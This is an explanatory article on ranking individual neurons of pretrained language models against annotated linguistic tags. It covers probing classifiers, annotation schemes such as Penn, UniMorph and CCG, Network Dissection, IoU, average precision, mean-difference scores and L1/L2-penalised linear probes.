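# Ranking the neurons of pretrained language models against annotated linguistic properties

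## Neurons, annotated text and probing classifiers

Neuron ranking is a way to study what information a language model contains about grammar and word meaning. A researcher takes sentences in which every word has a tag such as "noun" or "past tense", runs a trained model on them, and records each neuron's value for each word. The researcher then ranks the neurons by how closely their values follow the tag. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) applied the method to recurrent networks in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, and later studies applied it to BERT and related models. Researchers can use the rankings to study whether past tense is encoded in a handful of neurons or in thousands, whether Spanish and Russian plurals share neurons, and whether the model's predictions depend on the top-ranked neurons or those neurons only vary with the tag.

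### Vectors, activations and two kinds of neuron

A transformer, the architecture of BERT and most later language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions. Twelve successive layers then update that vector. In each layer, an attention block mixes in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer outputs a vector of the same length, so every token ends up with thirteen vectors of 768 numbers, including the initial one. The attention blocks make these vectors depend on context. For example, *make* gets different vectors in "I make" and "they make", so its vectors can reflect whether the verb is singular or plural.

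A neuron is one position in a layer's vector, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token in its context. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) reports that in RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, the neuron at position 624 of layer 9 responds most strongly to *supplied*, *deposited*, *supervised*, *paled* and *summoned*.

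The word "neuron" covers more than this, though. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of the field, use it for a single dimension of the output of any component, including the 64 dimensions of an attention head. Two kinds matter most. A *layer-output dimension* is one coordinate of the vector that a whole layer passes on. This is the usual neuron of the BERT-era studies, and Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, say outright that they keep the word even where the coordinate comes out of something as complicated as a transformer block. An *MLP neuron* sits inside the feed-forward block, which computes

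$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}},$$

where $x$ is the token's vector and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. One entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}})$ is one MLP neuron, and BERT-base has 3,072 of them per layer. An MLP neuron has a nonlinearity of its own. A layer-output dimension is a running total to which the attention block, the feed-forward block and all earlier layers contribute, and this difference bears on whether a grammatical label can sensibly attach to a single neuron at all.

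### Text with tags

A *property* is what annotators mark, such as tense or part of speech. A *label* is one of its values, such as past or noun, though Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues call each single tag a property. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues uses the sentence *Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA* as its worked example. The table below gives the survey's part-of-speech, chunk, CCG and semantic tags, but corrects the tag for *USA* from NP to NNP, the Penn tag for a singular proper noun. The two columns of morphological features follow the Universal Dependencies and UniMorph schemes.

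| Word | Penn | Universal Dependencies | UniMorph | Chunk | CCG | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | NNP | Number=Sing | SG | B-NP | `NP` | PER |
| receives | VBZ | Mood=Ind, Number=Sing, Person=3, Tense=Pres, VerbForm=Fin | 3, SG, PRS | B-VP | `((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP` | ENS |
| Netanyahu | NNP | Number=Sing | SG | B-NP | `NP` | PER |
| in | IN | – | – | B-PP | `PP/NP` | REL |
| the | DT | Definite=Def, PronType=Art | – | B-NP | `NP/N` | DEF |
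| capital | NN | Number=Sing | SG | I-NP | `N` | REL |
| of | IN | – | – | B-PP | `(NP\NP)/NP` | REL |
| USA | NNP | Number=Sing | SG | B-NP | `NP` | GEO |

The Penn Treebank is a corpus of English with hand-checked parses, and its part-of-speech tags also encode some inflection. *Proves* is tagged VBZ, *prove* VBP, *proved* VBD, *proven* VBN and *proving* VBG, so a study of part of speech that uses Penn tags is also partly a study of tense and number.

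Universal Dependencies and UniMorph both describe inflection in many languages as attributes with values. Universal Dependencies annotates words in running text, while UniMorph is a database of word forms without context, limited to nouns, verbs and adjectives. McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues (2018), in *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology*, show the difference with the Spanish *mandaba*, which can mean "I commanded" or "he commanded". Universal Dependencies marks it with the person that fits the sentence, while UniMorph lists it once for each person. The schemes also divide meaning differently. For example, Universal Dependencies has a single "imperfect" tense where UniMorph has past tense plus imperfective aspect. Kirov, Cotterell and colleagues (2018) estimate in *UniMorph 2.0* that about 68% of Universal Dependencies features have a direct UniMorph equivalent.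 McCarthy and colleagues wrote conversion rules, with corrections for each language, to reduce the mismatch.

Chunking divides a sentence into short, non-overlapping phrases. For example, it divides *Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA* into *Obama*, *receives*, *Netanyahu*, *in*, *the capital*, *of* and *USA*. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz (2000), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*, extracted chunks automatically from the Penn Treebank's parse trees and wrote them as one tag per word. B-NP marks the first word of a noun phrase, I-NP marks each later word in it, and O marks a word outside any chunk. Because each word has its own tag, a method that handles one word at a time can use information about phrases.

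CCG supertags (from Combinatory Categorial Grammar) contain much more syntactic information. The tag for *receives* describes a word that combines with a noun phrase on its right, then a prepositional phrase on its right, then a noun phrase on its left, to form a declarative sentence. Assigning the correct supertag to every word is therefore nearly the same as parsing the sentence.

Semantic tags classify words by meaning rather than grammar. The Penn scheme puts *Obama* and *USA* in the same category, but semantic tags separate a person (PER) from a place (GEO). They also mark *receives* as a present-tense event (ENS). *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (2017) proposed these language-neutral tags to address the shortcomings of part-of-speech tags in semantic parsing. They are one of seven annotation layers in the Parallel Meaning Bank, a corpus of translated texts that Abzianidze, van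 Noord and colleagues describe in *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (2020).

These tags contain errors and inconsistencies. McCarthy and colleagues found the Spanish verb form *vas* ("you go") labelled feminine plural because it ends the way many feminine plural nouns do. They also reproduce an example in which *refrescante*, an adjective with one form for both genders, has a masculine tag in the Portuguese data and no gender tag in the Spanish. Such problems can make a neuron look worse at detecting gender than it is. They can also make two languages look less alike than they are, which matters when a study compares neurons across languages.

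### From sentences to a table of activations

In each study, the researcher keeps the model's weights fixed, runs the tagged sentences through the model, and saves each neuron's activation on every word. This produces a table with one row per word, one column per neuron, and a final column for the word's label. Ranking methods are different ways of comparing the neuron columns with the labels.

A first obstacle is that taggers label whole words, while the models' tokenizers can split a word into pieces. BERT's tokenizer breaks *Mauritians* into *ma*, *uri*, *tian* and *s*, while GPT-2's gives *M*, *aur*, *it* and *ians*. In both cases the word has one tag but four vectors. Durrani and colleagues keep the vector of the last piece. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, average the vectors of all the pieces. In English the last piece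 often holds the inflectional ending, as it does here, so the choice may affect results for a property like number.

Researchers also have to decide which layers to include. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used only the final layer of multilingual BERT, which gives 768 columns. Durrani and colleagues joined all layers end to end, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 columns for BERT-base and 3,072 for ELMo, an older recurrent model with three layers of 1,024 dimensions. Joining the layers lets researchers rank neurons from different depths together, whereas a study of the final layer doesn't cover the rest of the network. It also takes more storage. At four bytes per number, all layers of BERT-base take about 40 kilobytes per word, or about 40 gigabytes for a million words. The NeuroX library has a 16-bit mode that halves this.

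The labels also come from different sources. For English, Durrani and colleagues used standard corpora: the Penn Treebank for part of speech, CCGbank for supertags, the CoNLL-2000 data for chunks and the Parallel Meaning Bank for semantic tags. Dalvi and colleagues had earlier taken 20,000 sentences from the training text of their translation models and tagged them automatically, so for part of speech and morphology they were comparing neurons with another program's output. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues worked with 36 languages, converting Universal Dependencies treebanks to UniMorph labels using McCarthy and colleagues' rules. They dropped every label with fewer than 100 distinct words in any of their data splits, which is statistically sensible but removed the future tense from the Spanish data.

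### Linear probes and their accuracy

A *probe* is a classifier that takes a word's activations from the frozen model and predicts its label. Most of the ranking literature either uses a linear probe or defines itself against one. Write $z$ for the word's activations, a list of $D$ numbers. The probe has a weight vector $\theta_l$ for each label $l$ and gives that label the probability

$$P(l \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z)}.$$

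The classifier computes a weighted sum of all activations for each label and predicts the label with the largest sum. Training changes the weights but not the language model. Since each weight belongs to one neuron and one label, researchers can use the trained weights as a rough guide to which neurons contributed most to the predictions.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses the example of a probe that labels 87.8% of unseen words correctly to show that an accuracy figure means nothing without a baseline. For word-level tags the baselines are high, because most words nearly always take the same tag. Dalvi and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall. On English part of speech, the rule scored 91.6% and the probe on their translation model scored 93.5%. The gap was wider on semantic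 tags, where the rule scored 84.2% and the probe 90.1%. In two of their twelve comparisons the probe did worse than the rule: on French morphology in the translation model (88.0% for the probe, 89.5% for the rule) and on French part of speech in the language model (92.4% for the probe, 92.8% for the rule). In Latin, the probe used by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had an average accuracy of just over 65%, the same as always guessing the most common label.

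Belinkov reports several studies in which probes decoded a good deal of linguistic information from models with random weights, so even an untrained network is a demanding baseline. A probe can also memorise words, so later work pairs it with control tasks.

A probe that clears such baselines shows that the activations contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses this information. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of a property, so the property could not help the model with its task. Probes could still predict it from the model's representations. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be absent or may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

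A probe's accuracy on the whole vector doesn't show where in the vector the information lies. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues distinguish *extrinsic* probing, which tests whether a property is present, from *intrinsic* probing, which examines how the dimensions encode it. Neuron ranking is a form of intrinsic probing.

### From concept to neurons, from neuron to concepts

A researcher can start from a concept, such as "past-tense verb", and rank all neurons by their importance to it. A researcher can also start from a neuron and identify which concepts it tracks, as Network Dissection did when it labelled the units of image networks. Sajjad and colleagues treat these as separate objectives.

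Some neuron always ranks first for a concept, even if none tracks it well, and that neuron may also respond to other things. Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron in a translation model that they describe as focused on the names of months. Nine of the ten words that activate it most are months, and the other is *presidential*. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani list a neuron in XLNet, a transformer from the same period as BERT, under third-person singular verbs. Its top words are *achieves*, *drops*, *installments*, *steps*, *lapses* and *refunds*. *Installments* can only be a noun, and several of the others could be nouns too, so the neuron may well respond to the final *-s* rather than the verb form, which its place in the verb ranking doesn't show.

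When either approach relies on annotation, it cannot rank a neuron highly for a distinction that no one has tagged in a corpus, even if the neuron's activations separate the cases cleanly.

### From hand inspection to ranking

The study of single neurons in language models began with visual inspection. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of individual memory cells. A recurrent network reads text one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotation marks or rose with the indentation of code. A quote cell kept its state for about 230 characters, although training had propagated errors back through only 100 characters.

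Such pictures are persuasive, but someone has to notice them. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) objected that it is hard to draw quantitative conclusions from inspecting cells, and that the method becomes less useful as networks grow.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used a linear classifier to find the most famous early neuron, which corresponds to sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted the classifier to predict positive or negative sentiment from the units, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and identified the sentiment unit by inspecting each unit's contribution. A threshold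 on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When they held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, the reviews were mostly favourable or unfavourable to match. Training only on reviews makes a sentiment neuron easier to find, so this result is weak evidence that a single unit would also capture tense or case.

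Dalvi and colleagues turned this kind of search into a general procedure. Earlier probing work on language had mostly treated the vector as a whole, while computer vision had a tradition of studying single units, and they set out to combine the two. They studied recurrent networks for translation and language modelling, with about 2,000 neurons in the translation encoder. Their method, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, trains a linear probe to predict a tagged property and ranks the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. A companion method needs no tags and identifies neurons that behave alike in separately trained copies of a model.

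The same group released its tools as NeuroX. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, a graphical program in which a user could rank neurons, view their activations on a text, and set them to zero or change their values to see how the translation changed. The 2023 library replaced this program with code that runs on transformer models and offers several competing ranking methods through one interface. By then, Durrani and colleagues had already applied Linguistic Correlation Analysis to BERT, XLNet and two versions of ELMo.

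## Scoring neurons one at a time, from Network Dissection to text

The simplest way to rank neurons is to score each one separately, using only its activations and the labels, without training a probe. The approach came to text from computer vision, where Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used it in *Network Dissection* to attach labels such as "crosswalk" to the units of image networks.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

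Bau and colleagues studied convolutional networks, in which each unit applies one small filter at every position of an image. For each image, a unit therefore produces a grid of activations, which are high wherever the unit's pattern appears. Network Dissection uses these grids to label the unit in six steps.

1. Collect images with detailed labels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black.
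2. Run the network on all the images and find the activation $T_k$ that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Each unit gets its own threshold, so units with generally large activations have no advantage.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation is above $T_k$. These pixels are the unit's mask, $M_k$.
4. For every concept $c$, compare the mask with the pixels $L_c$ that have that label, using intersection over union (IoU).
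5. Count the unit as a detector for the concept if the IoU is above 0.04.
6. If the unit passes for several concepts, keep the one with the highest IoU as its label.

The formula in step 4 is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $x$ runs over the images. The same arithmetic works on tagged text, with tokens in place of pixels. Suppose a neuron fires on 40 tokens, 50 tokens have the past-tense tag, and 30 tokens do both. Then 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 tokens do at least one of the two, and the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. This neuron loses points for the 10 tokens where it fires without the tag and for the 20 tagged tokens where it doesn't fire.

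The 0.5% threshold keeps scores low, so a cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that fires only inside it cannot score above 0.5/10 = 0.05. The maximum is even lower for common grammatical labels. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) used IoU to rank neurons for part-of-speech tags, and 6,660 of the 40,137 words in its data are singular common nouns. A neuron that fired on 0.5% of those 40,137 words, all of them singular common nouns, would score 0.03 and miss the cutoff. Researchers who apply IoU to text therefore have to choose a new threshold, and their choice affects which neurons rank highly.

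To check their labels, Bau and colleagues showed human raters the image regions that most strongly activated a unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The gap is wider in the first layer because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. Even in a later layer, a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was automatically labeled "crosswalk".

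Bau and colleagues compared whole networks by counting how many concepts had at least one detector in a layer. Networks trained to recognise scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to recognise objects. A network trained to colour greyscale images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contains no colour.

### Concepts taken from the sentences themselves

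A fixed list of concepts limits what a labelling procedure can find. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, used no such list when they studied convolutional networks that read text character by character. Some of the networks classified news, reviews or encyclopedia entries, and others translated sentences.

For each unit, Na and colleagues took the ten training sentences with the highest average activation and parsed them. Every word, phrase and morpheme in those sentences became a candidate concept. To test a candidate such as *the ball*, they repeated it until it was as long as an average sentence, ran the result through the network and recorded the unit's activation. They assigned each unit the three concepts that activated it most.

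In the last encoder layer of a translation network, one unit was matched with *what*, *who* and *where*, which have similar grammatical roles, and another with *sure*, *know* and *aware*. Units in early layers were matched with more morphemes and fewer phrases than units in later layers. Frequent concepts were also matched with more units. In the last layer of the news classifier, the correlation between a concept's frequency in the training text and its number of units was 0.73.

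Na and colleagues found that units were more active on training sentences containing their concepts than on random sentences, so the concepts have some connection to ordinary text. But the method assigns three concepts to every unit, even a unit that tracks nothing, and the training data contained no text like *the ball the ball the ball*. The reader also has to guess the category behind the three examples, since *what*, *who* and *where* might stand for question words, relative words or any words beginning with *wh*. With annotated text, a researcher can check more directly by counting how often the unit fires on words with each tag.

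### Combining concepts with logic

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept a fixed list of concepts and IoU but allowed a label to be a formula built with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The search keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each with one more concept, and repeats these steps up to a maximum formula length.

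Mu and Andreas first applied their method to an image network. Network Dissection labels one of the network's units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that covers pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields raises the IoU to 0.17. The layer's average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some improvement is expected, because the longer formulas include single concepts as special cases. They read the formulas for 128 random units and judged that 69% combined concepts meaningfully and 31% contained at least some unrelated concepts.

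Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an exact search and found that 10–40% of beam-search formulas were not the best available when concepts overlapped. They tested only image networks, but the problem may well arise in text, where words often have overlapping labels (a past-tense verb is also a verb and part of a verb phrase).

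Mu and Andreas used natural language inference for their language experiment. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Their model was a recurrent network with a classifier on top, and they examined the 1,024 neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer. Like a transformer's MLP neurons, these come just after a nonlinearity. They counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Each case was a whole sentence pair. The concepts recorded whether a Penn part-of-speech tag or one of 2,000 common words appeared in the premise or in the hypothesis, and four more recorded the amount of word overlap between the two.

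Many neurons matched crude rules. One fired mostly when the hypothesis contained *nobody*, a word strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. Another responded to pairs with *man* in the premise but not in the hypothesis. Mu and Andreas used the first rule to mislead the model. When they changed the hypothesis *The ladies are cooking* to *Nobody but the ladies are cooking*, the right answer changed from entailment to neutral, but the model predicted contradiction.

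They also measured the model's accuracy on the inputs where each neuron fired. Accuracy rose with the neuron's IoU in the image network (a correlation of 0.31) but fell with it in the language model (−0.60). Their explanation is that a short formula about words is too simple for the reasoning the task requires, so a neuron that fits one closely is probably following a shortcut. A high IoU therefore doesn't mean the neuron helps the model do its task well.

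A neuron can also score high with a formula that explains little about it. One neuron reached 0.586, more than any other example Mu and Andreas discuss, with a formula that requires a noun in the premise and excludes *sleeping*, *alone* and *nobody* from the hypothesis. Most sentence pairs probably meet those conditions. If a formula is true of every input, its IoU equals the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so any neuron that fires on 59% of inputs would score 0.59. Mu and Andreas list this neuron as not well explained.

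### Average precision

IoU treats all activations above the threshold alike and ignores differences below it. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that formulas found this way describe only a neuron's highest activations. They divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each.

Average precision avoids thresholds by using only the order of the activations. To calculate it, we sort the cases from highest to lowest activation. At each case that has the concept, we calculate what share of the cases so far have it, then we average these shares. If three of five sentences contain the concept, and they rank first, third and fourth, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. A neuron scores 1 if its activation is higher on every sentence with the concept than on any sentence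 without it. A random order scores roughly the proportion of sentences that have the concept.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, ranked units in this way for 1,641 concepts based on word senses. For each concept they collected 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and a similar number that didn't. They took a unit's highest activation on any token as its response to a sentence. Their units were the outputs of the linear layers inside each transformer block, which include the MLP neurons before their nonlinearity. RoBERTa-large has 221,184 of these units. At a cutoff of 0.95, the median word sense had seven "expert" units.

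The design of the test makes that number hard to interpret. For most concepts, the sentences without the concept did not contain the word at all, so a unit could score well by responding to the word in any sense. The test was stricter for the other 297 concepts, where both sets of sentences contained the same word, such as *chair*, meaning "professorship" in one set and "seat" in the other. No model had a unit above 0.985 for more than 5.72% of these concepts. Suau and colleagues suggest that such distinctions may require a set of units. The small number of experts is therefore better evidence that single units detect words than that they detect meanings.

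Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, applied the score to Pythia, a family of open language models. They represented each concept with 400 generated sentences about it and 1,000 about other things. In a pilot study on GPT-2, they repeated the search with different sentences and got sets of experts with an overlap (again intersection over union) of about 0.8.

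They then asked whether concepts that people consider similar share experts. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between shared experts and human similarity ratings was 0.79, close to the 0.84 between human raters. This result used a cutoff of 0.5, the lowest they tried. Since 400 of the 1,400 sentences were positive examples, a random order would score about 0.29, so a neuron that scores 0.5 is better than chance but still a poor detector. The sets of experts that best matched human judgement therefore included many neurons that would be unreliable on their own.

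### The mean difference

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a simpler score, which they call Probeless. They average each neuron's activation over the words with each label, then add up the differences between labels:

$$r_n = \sum_{z,z'} |q_n(z) - q_n(z')|,$$

where $q_n(z)$ is the average activation of neuron $n$ on words with label $z$. Suppose a neuron averages 0 on present-tense verbs, 1 on past-tense verbs and 4 on future-tense verbs. The three differences are 1, 4 and 3, so the score is 8 if each pair counts once. Most of it comes from the future tense, so a neuron can rank highly for tense while hardly separating present from past.

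The calculation needs only averaging and sorting, so it is much faster than training a probe. Antverg and Belinkov applied it to the layer-output dimensions of two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, and used the mean differences to change the models' predictions.

Fan and colleagues write the score differently. They compare words that have one label with all other words, and they leave out the absolute value:

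$$R(n, C) = \mu_n(C) - \mu_n(\hat{C}).$$

Here $\mu_n(C)$ is the neuron's average on words with the label and $\mu_n(\hat{C})$ is its average on the rest. If a neuron averages −3 on past-tense verbs and 0 elsewhere, it scores 3 with the absolute value and −3 without it, so it could fall from the top of a ranking to the bottom. For a property with two labels, such as singular and plural, the version without the absolute value ranks neurons for one label in the reverse order of the other. IoU and average precision also reward only high activations. This makes sense for MLP neurons, whose nonlinearity turns most negative inputs into values near zero. Layer-output dimensions can take strongly negative values, which can be as informative as positive ones.

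Neither version accounts for how much a neuron's activations vary. Suppose neuron A averages 10 on past-tense verbs and 8 on present-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, while neuron B averages 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A ranks first because its mean difference is 2 and B's is 1, but B separates the tenses far better. If the activations follow normal distributions and the tenses are equally common, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 54% of verbs correctly with A and 99% with B. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives 0.2 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks first.

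Fan and colleagues also tested a variant called MeanSelect, which divides the difference by the range between the neuron's highest and lowest activations. This would correct the order of A and B, but one extreme token can change the range. Pearson correlation, with the label coded as 0 or 1, is another solution. It equals

$$\rho = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the averages with and without the label, $p$ is the share of words that have it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all words. In the example, A has a correlation of 0.10 with the past tense and B has 0.93.

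Rare labels cause a separate problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 words are in the past tense. Neuron C has an activation of 1 on those 20 words and 0 on the rest. Neuron D is the same, except that it also has an activation of 1 on 20 other words. Half of D's firings are wrong, so its IoU is 0.5, compared with 1 for C. But the mean difference is 0.98 for D and 1 for C, because the 20 errors hardly affect an average over 980 words.

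Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found this weakness when they compared 18 scores on image and language models. They took neurons with a known or best-matching concept, removed half of the concept's labels at random, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. IoU fell for 94% of neurons, but the mean difference fell for only 60%. In a second test they added wrong labels, and both scores fell for more than 99% of neurons. Correlation passed both tests. Average precision, when activations are used to predict the concept, was borderline, failing only in a simulation with perfectly balanced labels.

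Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score matched neurons to concepts, using neurons whose correct concepts were known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, the mean difference 0.70 and this form of average precision 0.69. They attribute IoU's lower result than correlation's to the threshold, which discards information and rarely suits every neuron.

These figures come from pooling all pairs of neurons and concepts, so a score also does worse if its scale varies between concepts. Average precision varies in this way because its chance level depends on how common the concept is, but that doesn't matter when ranking neurons for a single concept. The mean difference's scale varies between neurons, which does matter for such a ranking. In practice, the choice of score affects which neurons rank highest. Fan and colleagues found that the top neurons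 by IoU and by mean difference overlapped by at most 30% in BERT.

### How the vision and language programmes differ

Network Dissection and the language studies use similar scores for different purposes.

| | Network Dissection | Neuron ranking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | From a unit to its best concept | From a concept to its best neurons |
| One case | A pixel | Usually a token, sometimes a sentence |
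| Neurons | Single units | Single neurons and groups |
| Concepts | A fixed list of objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours | Usually a fixed set of linguistic tags |
| Success | Many different concepts have a detector, and people accept the labels | A classifier predicts the tag from the top neurons, or changing them changes the output |

Network Dissection labels each neuron with the concept it scores highest on, whereas a ranking orders all the neurons by their scores for a single concept. Suppose a neuron scores 0.6 for words ending in *-ed* and 0.2 for past-tense verbs, and every other neuron scores below 0.2 for past-tense verbs. This neuron comes first in the past-tense ranking, although Network Dissection would label it "*-ed*".

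A pixel's label describes what is at that position in the image and a token's label describes one word, but the token's activations also depend on the rest of the sentence. A score based on the tag of *make* in "they make" therefore doesn't show whether a neuron tracks the verb or its plural subject. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, though, so a million pixels provide much less independent evidence than a million tokens.

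Bau and colleagues knew that a concept often corresponds to a combination of units, but they scored single units because they wanted to measure how far a network keeps concepts apart in separate units. After they randomly rotated the layer's axes, 80% fewer concepts had a detector. Researchers who rank language neurons more often want to know how many neurons it takes to predict a property, so they test groups. A small group can predict a property well even if no single neuron would count as a detector for it.

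Both programmes can describe neurons only in terms of the concepts on their lists. Mu and Andreas describe an image unit that responds to vertical rails, a concept missing from Broden. Its best formula was *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape*, which looks random until someone views the images. A neuron that responds to verbs of motion could look just as incoherent when described in part-of-speech tags.

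The measures of success also support different conclusions. A large number of detectors shows that many units align with named concepts, but high accuracy from the top-ranked neurons shows only that those neurons together contain information about a tag.

### What single-neuron scores miss

Mu and Andreas point out that scoring neurons separately has the advantage of examining the neurons' own behaviour, without a trained probe whose complexity is open to dispute. They also note that it cannot detect a concept distributed across several neurons.

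If 100 neurons each separate two labels by 0.2 standard deviations, as weakly as neuron A did, and their noise is independent, each one alone classifies only 54% of words correctly and would not look important. Their sum separates the labels by two standard deviations and classifies 84% correctly, because the noise partly cancels out.

A neuron can also be useful only in combination with another. Let $s$ be 1 for plural words and −1 for singular words, and let $u$ be random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose one neuron's activation is $s + u$ and another's is $u$. The first neuron alone predicts number poorly, and the second carries no information about it, so its mean difference is zero. But subtracting the second from the first gives $s$, so the two together identify number perfectly. Every score in this section would rank the second neuron at or near the bottom.

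Duplicate neurons cause the opposite error. If ten neurons carry the same signal with the same noise, they all get the same score and can fill the first ten places. A classifier using all ten does no better than one using a single copy, but adding a lower-scoring neuron with different information would improve it. A researcher who takes the top ten from such a ranking could wrongly conclude that adding neurons doesn't help.

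## Ranking neurons by the weights of a linear probe

A linear probe avoids some of these errors because it learns the weights of all neurons together. In the earlier example, one neuron carries number plus noise and another carries only the noise. A probe can give them weights of 1 and −1, so a ranking by absolute weight treats them equally. Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA), Dalvi and colleagues' method, ranks neurons this way.

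*Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2022) uses what statisticians call a shrinkage method. It trains one probe on all the neurons, with a penalty that shrinks the weights that contribute little, and ranks the neurons by the weights that remain. The same probe provides a separate ranking for every label. Training a probe on every possible set of neurons and keeping the best set would be more direct, but there are far too many sets. Even adding one neuron at a time, with a new probe for each candidate, would take nearly 50 million probes to rank all 9,984 neurons of BERT-base.

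### The loss and its penalties

The probe is the softmax classifier described earlier, with one weight for every pair of neuron and label. With 9,984 neurons and the 44 part-of-speech tags in the English data, that makes 439,296 weights. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2,$$

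where $z_i$ is the list of activations for word $i$ and $l_i$ is its correct label. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. A word adds 0.11 to it if the correct label gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gets 0.1. The L1 norm $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and $\|\theta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The researcher sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which control how much each penalty counts.

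Without a penalty, the size of a weight can be meaningless. If a neuron has a weight of 5 for every label, it adds the same amount to every label's weighted sum and changes no prediction, yet it could rank first for every label. Either penalty removes such weights, because setting them to zero lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

The two penalties affect small weights differently. Reducing a weight by 0.01 lowers the L1 penalty by $0.01\lambda_1$, whether the weight is 3 or 0.03. A weight stays nonzero only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty, so neurons that don't help end up with weights of zero. Under the L2 penalty, the reduction in the penalty is proportional to the weight. Large weights shrink a lot, but weights near zero shrink very little, so most neurons keep a small weight.

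The L1 and L2 penalties also distribute weight differently across correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and their weights must sum to 1.0. The L1 penalty is $1.0\lambda_1$ however the weight is divided, so if one neuron is slightly less noisy, it can receive nearly all of it. The L2 penalty is $\lambda_2$ if one neuron has all the weight but only $0.5\lambda_2$ if each has 0.5, so it pushes the weights towards an even split.

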